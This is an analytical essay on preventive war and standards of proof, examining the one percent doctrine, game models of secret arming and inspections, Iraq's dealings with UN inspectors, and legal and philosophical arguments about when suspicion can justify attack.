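A country would be reckless to ignore every unlikely threat. If it faces a hundred independent threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. But if it attacked all hundred, it would on average fight 99 unnecessary wars to reach one real threat, and it has enough troops for very few wars. It needs ways of checking many suspicions that take few resources, and probabilities to decide which suspicions deserve more than that.

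In practice, the administration chose among threats without admitting it. A Washington Monthly review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, pointed out that the administration had not treated every one percent threat as a certainty. The reviewer argued that since almost anything has a one percent chance of happening, the rule let officials act whenever they liked and ignore analysis they did not want. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, noted that the government applied the doctrine to terrorism and military threats but not to climate change.

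Fear may explain some of this selectiveness. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people frightened by a possible disaster neglect how unlikely it is and exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. Stern and Wiener agree that this happened after September 11, but add that people tend to make the opposite mistake before a disaster, when nothing like it has happened recently. A rule designed only to restrain frightened governments would not correct that second mistake.

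Sunstein's approach is hardest to apply when nobody knows the probability. He distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and allows more room for worst-case thinking under uncertainty. Cheney's one percent was not a measurement, and by Tenet's account the analyst at the briefing had offered no number. If an official thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the formula should use the average, about 5 percent. An official who is unsure of a very low estimate may therefore have good reason to act on a higher one, but not to treat the threat as certain.

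Other critics think Sunstein relies too much on calculation. The Times Higher Education review *Between Iraq and a hard place* accused him of looking for "a technical tool to decide matters for us", and Waldron complained that he said too little about who bears the burdens of a precaution and who benefits. The complaint is fair when applied to preventive war, because the formula does not determine how much weight an American president should give an Iraqi life. In the example above, that choice moved the threshold from under 1 percent to about 41 percent.

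### How far the doctrine explains the invasion of Iraq

Suskind presented the invasion of Iraq as an application of the doctrine. In his account, as Judis (2006) summarises it in *Panic Attack*, Cheney reasoned that even a one percent chance of Saddam making a nuclear weapon and passing it to terrorists was too high. Judis warned that if other countries, such as India and Pakistan, adopted this reasoning, it could lead to a series of wars.

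The administration's published strategy resembled the doctrine. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for action against threats "before they are fully formed" and argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting under uncertainty. Unlike Cheney's remark, it did not name a probability or say that officials should treat a doubtful threat as certain.

In public, officials said that Iraq had the weapons, rather than arguing that a small chance of them was enough. In a clip replayed by Michigan Public (2007), Cheney said of Saddam, "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons", which went well beyond the agencies' estimate. Many experts outside the government were also convinced. An account published by Brookings describes a meeting before the war attended by nearly twenty former UN weapons inspectors. When someone asked whether anyone doubted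 that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, nobody did. Waldron thought that even unsure officials would have put the chance of Iraqi weapons at perhaps one in three or one in five.

Those odds put the chance that Saddam had the weapons well above one percent, but the chance that he would use them against the United States or give them to terrorists may have been about that low. If an official put the first chance at 80 percent and the second, assuming he had the weapons, at 2 percent, the chance of both was 1.6 percent. The doctrine would have mattered for the second estimate, where the agencies had little evidence and low confidence, although the public debate was mostly about the first.

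The administration also had other motives. Common Dreams' *After Thousands Have Died, Tenet Comes Clean* (2007) quotes a passage in which Tenet doubted that weapons of mass destruction were "even the principal cause" of the war. Suskind himself argued that Bush invaded partly to show other states that he would enforce new rules, and Jervis thought the war made sense only as part of a plan to spread democracy in the Middle East. A one percent rule would have applied at least as strongly to North Korea and Pakistan, but the United States invaded neither.

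The doctrine probably made it easier for officials to dismiss doubts about Iraq, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding reason for the invasion. Bush did not always follow it afterwards. In 2007 he refused to bomb Syria's reactor, although he almost certainly thought there was at least a one percent chance that it was meant for weapons.

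## Why a suspected state struggles to prove its innocence

A suspected state knows that its rivals are watching it and may attack. It may decide not to arm because it fears an attack, or to arm because it expects to escape notice. The probability of a threat therefore depends partly on how ready other states are to attack and how much they can see, although the calculations behind the action threshold treat that probability as fixed.

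Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but still obstructed inspectors for years, even though a state with no banned weapons would seem able to clear itself easily by letting its rivals look.

### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014) model the problem mathematically in *Known Unknowns*. A weaker state, the target, first decides whether to invest in a new weapon. If it invests, it pays at once but receives the weapon only after a delay. During the delay, a stronger state gets possibly wrong or incomplete information about what the target has done and decides whether to attack. If the stronger state does not attack and the target has invested, the weapon arrives and the balance of power shifts.

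With perfect information, the two states stay at peace. The stronger state can threaten to attack if it sees the target arming, and the target will believe the threat as long as a war now would be less harmful to the stronger state than facing the finished weapon later. The target then has no reason to pay for a weapon it will never get, so it does not arm, and the stronger state has no weapons program to attack. This holds however much the weapon would have changed the balance of power.

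The threat of preventive attack works less well if the target might arm unnoticed. If the stronger state attacked only on clear evidence, the target would be tempted to build the weapon secretly and reveal it once it was finished. The stronger state knows this, so it cannot treat a lack of evidence as a sign of restraint, and it may attack on ambiguous evidence or none. An innocent target cannot reassure the stronger state by promising not to arm, because a guilty one would make the same promise.

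### A simplified game

A much simpler game than Debs and Monteiro's shows how this can lead to mistaken attacks. Suppose the stronger state has no useful information. As in the earlier examples, it would lose 100 if the target got the weapon and 10 by attacking, and an attack works half the time. The weapon is worth 100 to the target and costs 60 to build. Apart from any effect on the weapon program, an attack does the target the same damage whether or not it is arming.

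Neither state can follow a fixed plan. If the target never armed, the stronger state would never attack, so the target would gain by arming. If the target always armed, the stronger state would always attack, and the target would keep the weapon only half the time. That is worth 50 to the target, less than the cost of 60 to arm.

The game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side acts only some of the time. The probabilities can represent what each side cannot predict about the other, so leaders need not actually choose at random.

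In this equilibrium, the target arms with a probability equal to the action threshold, C / (qL), which is 20 percent here. At that probability, the stronger state gains nothing on average from attacking. The stronger state attacks 80 percent of the time, which leaves the target with a 60 percent chance of keeping a weapon it builds. With that chance, the target does equally well on average whether or not it arms.

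Because the stronger state cannot tell who is arming, 80 percent of its attacks hit innocent targets. Suppose it buys better bombs, which raise an attack's chance of working to 80 percent.

| | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target arms | 20% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the stronger state attacks | 80% | 50% |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | 80% | 87.5% |
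| Mistaken attacks in 100 plays of the game | 64 | About 44 |

Better bombs discourage the target from arming, so a larger share of the targets that the stronger state attacks are innocent, and its government should be less confident that any particular war was necessary. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result in their full model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In the simplified game, however, the total number of mistaken attacks falls, because the stronger state doesn't have to attack as often to discourage arming.

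Good intelligence can prevent all mistaken attacks. Suppose the stronger state has spies who sometimes detect arming and never raise a false alarm, and it attacks only when they report arming. If an attack works half the time, a chance of detection above 80 percent is enough to deter the target from arming. If an attack works 80 percent of the time, a chance above 50 percent is enough. The stronger state then does not attack. An innocent target should therefore want its rival to have good information, even if it is imperfect.

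### What inspectors learn besides the truth about weapons

The game leaves out the danger that inspectors may learn things that help an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. For an arms control agreement to work, inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

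Suppose a rival would be reassured only by inspections with at least an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating, but any inspections with more than a 60 percent chance would also show it how to overthrow the target's government. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both states. Without this trade-off, Coe and Vaynman argue, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the target could open up until its rival was satisfied. In their view, hidden arming can therefore explain war only if the inspecting state also cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees.

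States with no secret weapons have refused inspections to hide their weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if they revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", France might doubt Britain's promise to defend it. But Britain did agree to limits on battleships, which other countries could count without inspectors because the ships took years to build, usually in the open.

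Careful design can make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit nearly any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The two countries later agreed on narrower inspections for the treaty that abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials also devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a missile factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

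Iraq would have been a much harder case. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam from assassins. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but inspectors who toured them would have learned how he guarded himself. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security.

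Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself. If a ruler hiding weapons and a ruler afraid for his safety would both keep inspectors out of their palaces, the obstruction is weak evidence of hidden weapons. Iran's refusal to let inspectors return to the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025 is ambiguous in the same way. Iran may be hiding work on a bomb, or hiding surviving equipment from two countries that have since attacked it again.

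### Iraq destroys the evidence

Fear for Saddam's safety cannot explain all of Iraq's behaviour, because Iraq did hide weapons at first. The UN's 1991 ceasefire resolution required Iraq to give up its banned weapons in a way that inspectors could verify. Sanctions could then end only if the Security Council agreed, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

In a lecture based partly on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said the regime's weapons scientists had recommended admitting everything, since inspectors would be able to go anywhere and the programmes were too big to hide. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. As inspectors arrived at some sites, Iraqis were taking documents out through the back door.

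That summer a team led by David Kay photographed trucks carrying away equipment whose only use was in a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis a way to save face by suggesting that they had misread the resolution. They insisted that they had no such programme, but soon admitted that they did. Inspectors and diplomats came to expect Iraq to lie until it was caught, an approach that American officials called "cheat and retreat".

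Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors had not found. Officials feared an attack if they admitted to having more, so they destroyed the weapons in secret, along with many of the records. This also destroyed the best evidence that Iraq no longer had the weapons. When officials began to admit the destruction in 1992, inspectors could not establish how much Iraq had burned, blown up or buried.

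*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq faced for the next decade. The sanctions would stay if it kept denying its past programmes, but confessing to more of them would prove that its previous declarations had been false, and the sanctions would probably stay anyway. Some of the secrets were also crimes, such as testing biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials often spoke of wanting to avoid the fate of the Nuremberg defendants.

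The dilemma led Iraq's leaders to tell some unconvincing stories. In the spring of 1995, inspectors confronted them with strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to it so that France and Russia could argue for easing sanctions. Kamil objected that the inspectors would then reopen every other file. In July Iraq compromised. It admitted making biological agents in large quantities but denied ever putting them into weapons.

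Kamil fled to Jordan a few weeks later. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they gathered the documents they had been hiding, put them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted to inspectors to look there. In a 2004 review, the CIA called the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, outsiders mostly concluded from the documents that Iraq was an excellent liar and would disclose its secrets only when it had to.

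Even direct orders to cooperate with inspectors did not always work. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to comply. Some employees had hidden documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or expecting the regime to fall. An intelligence agency that assumed Saddam controlled everyone in Iraq would have blamed him for all of this.

### Punishment with or without compliance

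A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if the state believes that complying will spare it the punishment. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Reid Pauly argues that Iraq stopped believing this. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Pauly thinks that accounts centred on Iraq's disorder place too little blame on the United States.

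American officials later confirmed his suspicion. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. That year, after telling a private meeting that Iraq had nothing left to hide, "not even one screw", he ended cooperation with the inspectors.

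This is better evidence of his beliefs than a public speech, since he had little reason to deceive his closest colleagues about it. He also said he was afraid they might not believe him.

Saddam may have underestimated the danger of refusing. The United States and Britain responded in December 1998 with four days of air strikes. Schram (2020) argues in *When Deterrence Fails* that the success of such limited attacks can make the targeted state bolder, because it comes to expect more bombing instead of an invasion. This fits the recorded discussions from 1998, in which Saddam thought bombing was likely and full-scale war was not.

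It fits the last months before the invasion less well. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and by February 2003 an Iraqi official was telling Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, that war would come whatever anyone did. He may have been right, since Pauly reports that in March Bush said privately that the United States would invade even if Saddam left the country.

During those months Iraq again damaged its case by trying to look innocent. Its officials removed old information from their declarations in case someone read it as a new violation. They also ordered staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication, although Iraq had none. Colin Powell played one such intercepted message to the Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons.

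### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

A popular explanation for Iraq's secrecy is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons. He had used chemical weapons in the war with Iran in the 1980s and believed they had helped save him. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that he deliberately left Iran unsure whether he had them, and the Iraq Survey Group took a similar view. A ruler in that position has no good way to reassure one enemy without exposing himself to another, because both can read the inspectors' reports.

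UN inspectors suggested this explanation to Washington and London as early as 1992, and it may account for some of the secrecy in Iraq's first year of disarmament. But Pauly found no new evidence for it in the captured records, which mostly show officials worrying about what the United States and the Security Council would do with a confession. Iraq also told the UN repeatedly that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to frighten Iran. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's doubts even if he hadn't planned to create them.

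Braut-Hegghammer's records from early 2002 are also evidence against a bluff. Iraqi officials considered answering American and British accusations by publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. They decided against it because the documents would have exposed former suppliers, spread weapons-making knowledge and revealed details of Iraq's missiles. None of them wrote that publication would reveal an active programme, and deterring Iran was not among the main reasons they gave.

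### Lake's objection

Debs and Monteiro think their model explains the American invasion of Iraq without assuming that either side was irrational. After the September 11 attacks, American leaders feared an Iraqi bomb more and trusted their intelligence agencies less to detect one in time. They also expected to win a war easily. A state will attack on weaker evidence when it expects a larger loss from a rival's weapons, has poorer information and can win easily.

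The political scientist David Lake objects that states always have secrets and can always break promises, so these problems cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which actually had a nuclear weapons programme. He attributes the war largely to bias and self-deception. In his view, the Bush administration ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and failed to estimate honestly what an occupation would cost, while Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were and sent mixed signals to several audiences at once.

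Debs and Monteiro have a good answer on North Korea, which is that the costs and benefits of attacking differ from case to case. North Korea could have done terrible damage to South Korea with conventional weapons. In the simplified game, if an attack costs 60 instead of 10 and works half the time, the stronger state should not attack even if it is certain that the target is arming, because the attack would prevent an average loss of only 50. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few ways to use force against the country.

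They also defend Saddam's choices as risky but rational. He hoped that France or Russia would stop the invasion, and that if they failed, American casualties would turn the public against the war. They argue that his mixed signals to several audiences cannot explain why war came in 2003, because he had been sending them for more than a decade.

Their account is weaker on the American side. Lake points out that nearly everyone in the administration was sure that Iraq was developing banned weapons, while the model is about a government that knows it is uncertain. The model can explain why Iraq's secrecy made suspicion reasonable in 2002, but an uncertain government should have become less suspicious when inspectors returned and found no sign of the weapons. Three months of inspections did little to reduce American suspicion.

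The two explanations are partly compatible, since people can be biased about a question that is also hard to answer. In an early example that Braut-Hegghammer found, the CIA judged in October 1991 that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to keep its future options open than to avoid admitting past offences. That was sensible at the time. The nuclear scientist Mahdi Obeidi, whom Pauly quotes, recalled that Saddam briefly ordered work on centrifuges to resume after the Gulf War. But the agencies never seriously revisited the judgement, even as Iraq disclosed more.

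Iraq is also an imperfect test because historians disagree about what the war was for. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which stresses weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better proof of Iraq's innocence might have made the war harder to justify without preventing it.

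### What inspections can prove about an absence

Before the war, Americans disagreed about whether inspections could show that Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association argued that they could do so with high confidence, though perhaps not with as much certainty as an occupation. The Washington Institute warned of a false sense of security, because IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq before 1990 and completely missed its nuclear weapons programme. But those inspectors had mostly visited sites that Iraq chose to declare. The teams that arrived in 1991 had the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered the programme within months.

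Even with full access, inspectors can come much closer to showing that a state has no enrichment plant than that it has no bomb designers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into a weapon. To verify the first, inspectors must watch reactors, enrichment plants and similar facilities, which are usually large and few. To verify the second, they might have to search many military bases for work that a small team can do quickly and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives.

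A state may also be unable to prove that it destroyed its old weapons. Suppose it made 1,000 chemical bombs and blew them all up in a pit, and inspectors can identify the remains of 900. The other 100 may be fragments too small to recognise, or they may be intact in a warehouse. More digging may reduce the number missing, but even an honest state cannot restore records it has burned. Iraq faced this problem in 2003. Its officials proposed ways to resolve the remaining questions about its old weapons, and Blix thought some of these proposals could have worked within months, though the accounts would never have balanced completely.

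Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors watching every possible site would have satisfied the United States, and cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence. The group did largely settle what weapons Iraq had, but it searched after an invasion had removed the government, when Saddam no longer had a regime to protect from the searchers. Its success shows that such a search was physically possible, but not that a ruler who feared for his life would have allowed one.

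No search can establish what a government will decide later. If Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work after sanctions ended, as the Survey Group concluded, a perfect inspection in 2002 would have cleared Iraq only for the time being. Inspectors would have had to stay to detect a restart. They would probably have had years to detect a nuclear programme, even by the October 2002 estimate, but much less time to detect chemical weapons production, because Iraq had once been able to make those weapons almost on demand.

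## Who must prove the threat, and how firmly

Inspectors can reduce doubt about a suspected weapons programme but seldom remove it, and some governments refuse to let them in. A state deciding whether to attack then needs a rule for handling the remaining doubt.

Suppose a state's intelligence agencies see a 30 percent chance that a rival has a secret nuclear weapons programme. The rival refuses inspections, and if the programme exists, it will produce a weapon in two years. Many international lawyers would require the state to prove its case to a high standard before attacking. Others would relax the standard if the stakes were high or the rival had behaved badly. The American government argued in 2002 that a state may have to act despite its uncertainty. Whichever rule the state adopts, someone must judge whether the evidence satisfies it.

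### Evidence in the International Court of Justice

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Most lawyers think self-defence also covers an imminent attack, but most also regard preventive force as illegal without the Council's approval.

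International courts place the burden of proof on the side that relies on a fact, so a state that claims self-defence must prove that an attack took place and who carried it out. The standard of proof is less settled. James Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, finds four standards in the decisions of international courts.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Would a 30 percent chance meet it? |
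|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Some indication that the claim is true | Possibly |
| Preponderance | The claim is more likely true than not | No |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely true than not | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The claim is virtually indisputable | No |

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has never said which standard of proof applies to claims of self-defence. *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986) dealt with American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States said it was helping to defend El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan attacks. The court rejected this argument. It had some evidence of Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but not enough to show that they amounted to armed attacks.

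The court was similarly strict about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, which came after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. Iran denied responsibility and said that Iraq, then at war with Iran, had been attacking neutral ships. Other mines moored near the frigate carried Iranian serial numbers, which the court found "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had failed to prove an Iranian armed attack, but rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds.

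Three of the judges complained that the court had not explained what proof would have been enough. Judge Thomas Buergenthal asked whether the evidence had to be convincing, overwhelming or something else. Green infers that the court was applying the "clear and convincing" standard in both cases, because it rejected evidence that pointed towards Iran but did not demand near certainty. In a single 2005 judgment, however, the court applied different standards to similar claims by the Congo and Uganda. Amanda Bills, in a thesis on the court's practice, finds that the court has demanded "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of some grave allegations and been more flexible elsewhere.

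### O'Connell's standard

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American international lawyer, argues that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. Green thinks this standard suits the problem because a balance of probabilities is too little to justify starting a war, and a state under attack cannot be expected to gather proof beyond reasonable doubt before it responds. O'Connell also found that the United States claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when it bombed Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998.

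These claims show that American officials thought they needed to sound certain, but not that they had met the standard. The United States destroyed the al-Shifa plant in Sudan, which it suspected of making chemical weapons for Osama bin Laden. James Steinberg, President Clinton's deputy national security adviser at the time, writes in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (2005) that the evidence strongly pointed to the presence of chemicals used in making such weapons. Even he calls the debate over what the plant was for inconclusive.

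The court's cases concerned attacks that had already happened. Iranian serial numbers on nearby mines did not satisfy the judges, so a 30 percent chance of a secret programme would not either. On the usual reading of the Charter, even a proven programme would not by itself justify an attack, because building a weapon is not an armed attack.

A government that rejects this reading could still adopt O'Connell's standard as a policy for preventive force. In the hypothetical case it would not attack, and would have two years to try sanctions, diplomacy and better spying. If it held back in ten such cases, about three of the rivals would have programmes and might get the bomb. But if an attack works half the time, attacking all ten would stop only one or two of those programmes, and the state would have attacked about seven countries that had none.

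### Luban's case against a general licence

The philosopher David Luban gives a moral reason for being strict. In his 2004 article *Preventive War*, whose central sections later appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), he judges a rule of war by what would happen if states generally followed it. He argues that a rule allowing any state to attack a rival that might become dangerous would make wars too frequent and routine.

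Many states have a rival whose growing strength worries them, and under such a rule each could find grounds to attack. The rival would know this and have more reason to strike first. Steinberg cites the competitive mobilisations before the First World War as an example of how fear of surprise can hurry states into fighting. Leaders also misread evidence and tend to think the worst of their enemies, so a general rule that worked well for perfectly informed governments could work badly for real ones.

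Luban would allow preventive war, under certain conditions, against a serious threat from a rogue state, by which he means roughly a militaristic state with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and growing means of doing so. A threat to another country's standard of living would not count, nor would one whose seriousness was unrelated to the suspected state's deliberate actions. This exception limits which states may be attacked but does not lower the standard of proof. In the hypothetical case, the rival's record might make it a rogue state, but there would still be a 70 percent chance that it had no secret programme.

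Preventive war also harms people who have done nothing to deserve it. Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, observes that it may once have been reasonable to make a state wait until it was attacked, because it could often still defend itself successfully afterwards. A surprise nuclear attack might make that impossible. But when a state attacks years in advance, many of the soldiers it kills have taken no part in any plan to attack it, and some may be conscripts who never would have. The harm is worse if the intelligence was wrong and there was no such plan.

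### Waxman and the reasonable mistake

A fixed high standard of proof is hardest to defend when the possible loss is enormous and the evidence is unlikely to improve. Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, expects future crises to be like this, with intelligence that reasonable people can dispute and nobody can settle with high certainty. *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* (Waxman, 2009) considers a test of objective reasonableness, under which the attacker's belief must have been reasonable given the information it had.

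In criminal law, a shopkeeper who shoots a robber holding a realistic toy gun may have a defence, because a reasonable person would also have thought the gun was real. He would not have one for shooting a customer just because the customer had a hand in his pocket, however sincere his fear. Under this approach, a government could act lawfully even if it was wrong about a weapons programme, but it could not rely on fear alone or ignore evidence that its fear was mistaken.

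How much evidence it is reasonable to require depends partly on what could go wrong. Waxman points out that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about how to balance risks and combat the spread of weapons. He adds that these choices matter even to lawyers who want the Security Council to decide, since its members must also judge uncertain intelligence.

High stakes can also justify a higher standard of proof. Judge Rosalyn Higgins of the International Court of Justice wrote that "the graver the charge", the more confidence a court needs in the evidence. The formula for the action threshold allows action on weaker evidence when the threatened loss is larger, but requires stronger evidence when the response would be more destructive. The hypothetical case would meet the 20 percent threshold from the earlier example, but not the 40 percent threshold for a response twice as destructive.

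If the standard of proof depends on the estimated harm from the threat and from war, a government that makes both estimates can adjust the standard to suit its case. Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials described the worst that Saddam might do and the best that an occupation might achieve. Because a flexible standard is only as reliable as these estimates, the attacker should have to defend them as well as the intelligence.

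### When the suspect refuses inspections

A state that refuses inspections withholds the evidence that could clear it, so it seems reasonable to make it carry part of the burden of proof. Only that state can open its laboratories, and it may have promised to do so by treaty. Steinberg suggests that repeated violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become an agreed ground for preventive force, much as many governments now accept genocide as a ground for intervention. In November 2002 the Security Council put part of the burden on Iraq by giving it a "final opportunity" to disarm and requiring a full declaration of its weapons programmes.

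The International Court of Justice decided its first case in 1949, after mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, so the court allowed it to rely more heavily on inference and circumstantial evidence. But the judges also said that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. Green criticises the judgment for moving between strict and lenient language within a page. The distinction is still useful, because a court can accept indirect evidence without presuming that the accused state is responsible.

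In the oil platforms case, the United States argued more broadly that Iran's own illegal conduct in the Gulf should prevent it from winning. Iran replied that "clean hands" was not an independent rule of law. The court set the issue aside, noting that it would have to examine both countries' conduct anyway. A suspected state's bad behaviour likewise cannot establish that a particular weapons programme exists.

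Refusing inspections is some evidence of a secret programme, but innocent states also resist them, often because they fear that inspectors will expose their weaknesses. Suppose 90 percent of states with a secret programme would refuse and 60 percent of innocent ones would too. An analyst who began with an estimate of 22 percent should raise it to about 30 percent after a refusal. If the agencies reached the figure in the hypothetical case this way, the government cannot cite the refusal as a further reason to believe in the programme, because that would count the same evidence twice.

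A more carefully designed inspection would make a refusal more informative. The state could offer inspectors from neutral countries, for example, and let the rival shield its missile designs and its leaders' homes. If only 20 percent of innocent states would refuse those terms, a refusal would raise the same initial estimate from 22 percent to about 56 percent. The state would give up little by making this offer, and an innocent rival might accept it.

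Lawyers distinguish between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the judge. A state that defies inspections can fairly be given the first duty, since only it can supply the access and records. The second would require it to prove that no programme exists anywhere on its territory, which even an honest state may be unable to do. In the hypothetical case, the refusal could justify sanctions, a deadline and closer surveillance, but it would not turn a 30 percent chance into proof.

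### "Even if uncertainty remains"

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 held that a grave enough threat could justify acting first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack." President Bush had said that June that containment could not work when "unbalanced dictators" might secretly give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. A government that can neither deter an attack nor see it coming may never have better evidence than it has now.

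The wording of the American policy is narrower than many readers assumed. It covers uncertainty about when and where an enemy will strike, but assumes that the enemy is planning to. Someone who knows that a neighbour means to burn down his house, but not on which night, has good reason to act early, and a much stronger one than someone who merely suspects the neighbour of buying petrol. In Iraq, the American government applied the policy to a case that also involved doubt about whether an attack was planned at all.

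In *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, Keller and Mitchell trace some of the confusion to the words officials used. The strategy called preventive attacks "preemptive", which associated them with preemption's better legal reputation. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" put chemical, biological and nuclear weapons into one category, so evidence of chemical weapons could seem to support a warning about nuclear attack. A standard of proof is of little use unless the government specifies which threat it is trying to prove.

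Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, described the policy more cautiously soon after its release. She said that the number of justified cases would always be small, that a government must first exhaust other means, and that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh" those of acting. These conditions were sensible, but the administration kept the right to decide when they were met. In the hypothetical case, one official could follow the strategy's reasoning and support an attack because the threat was so large, while another could cite Rice's conditions and oppose it because the state still had two years.

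### Gray's defence of preventive war

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, defends preventive war more candidly in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007). He calls it "shooting on suspicion" and accepts that it is a gamble. He thinks that states have fought for preventive reasons throughout history, and that a government that demands perfect intelligence has in effect decided never to attack. In his view, the intelligence only has to be "good enough" to guide action.

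Gray nevertheless sets conditions that would exclude many attacks.

- The government must expect other means to fail, though it need not have tried them all first.
- The danger must be too great to tolerate.
- The expected benefits must be far greater than the costs.
- The attack must have a high probability of military success.

He wants some support from other countries but would not give them a veto. He prefers a raid to an invasion and occupation because he doubts that the United States can remake foreign societies by force. He distinguishes preventive war from what he calls precautionary war, in which a state attacks a country that might one day become a threat, without being strongly convinced that a threat is developing.

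On these terms the hypothetical attack probably fails. Agencies that think there is probably no programme do not have a strong conviction that there is one, so the attack looks precautionary. A raid with only a 50% chance of working does not have a high probability of success either. Gray might still favour an attack if the government had a better military plan and was sure that sanctions would fail. He suspects that people who ask for more time often just want to prevent any military action, but in this case two years would let the state find out whether the sceptics were right.

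Gray's argument is weakest on the law. He reads the Charter's right of self-defence as permitting preventive action, then concedes that this reading leaves "no legal constraint" on a state's decision to use force. The target could also use this reading to claim that it was arming or striking first in self-defence. Gray answers that states scarcely need foreign examples to encourage them. That is true of a government that already believes its survival is at stake, but the prospect of condemnation by other countries may influence a less desperate one.

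### How much Dipert thinks a state must know

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert accepts some preventive wars but demands far stronger evidence than Gray does. He thinks most objections to preventive war are really objections to acting on poor knowledge. If a state knew for certain that a rival would destroy it in two years, and could prevent this only by attacking now, few people would tell it to wait.

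Dipert imagines a violent neighbour who has attacked your family and sworn to do so again. He has just received a weapon that could kill all of you. You do not know when he will use it, and no police will come. Dipert thinks you may attack first, provided you have strong enough reasons for your beliefs. A state in this position would need strong evidence for each of four claims.

- The threat to its existence is substantial.
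- The rival will eventually attack.
- The attack will be unjustified.
- Waiting will seriously increase the danger.

He calls the necessary strength of evidence the epistemic threshold. It can vary somewhat with the size of the threat and the number of people an attack would kill, but the evidence for the rival's hostility and weapons must always be "all but certain", not just "somewhat likely". The state also needs good reason to trust its sources, which includes checking how often similar sources have been right.

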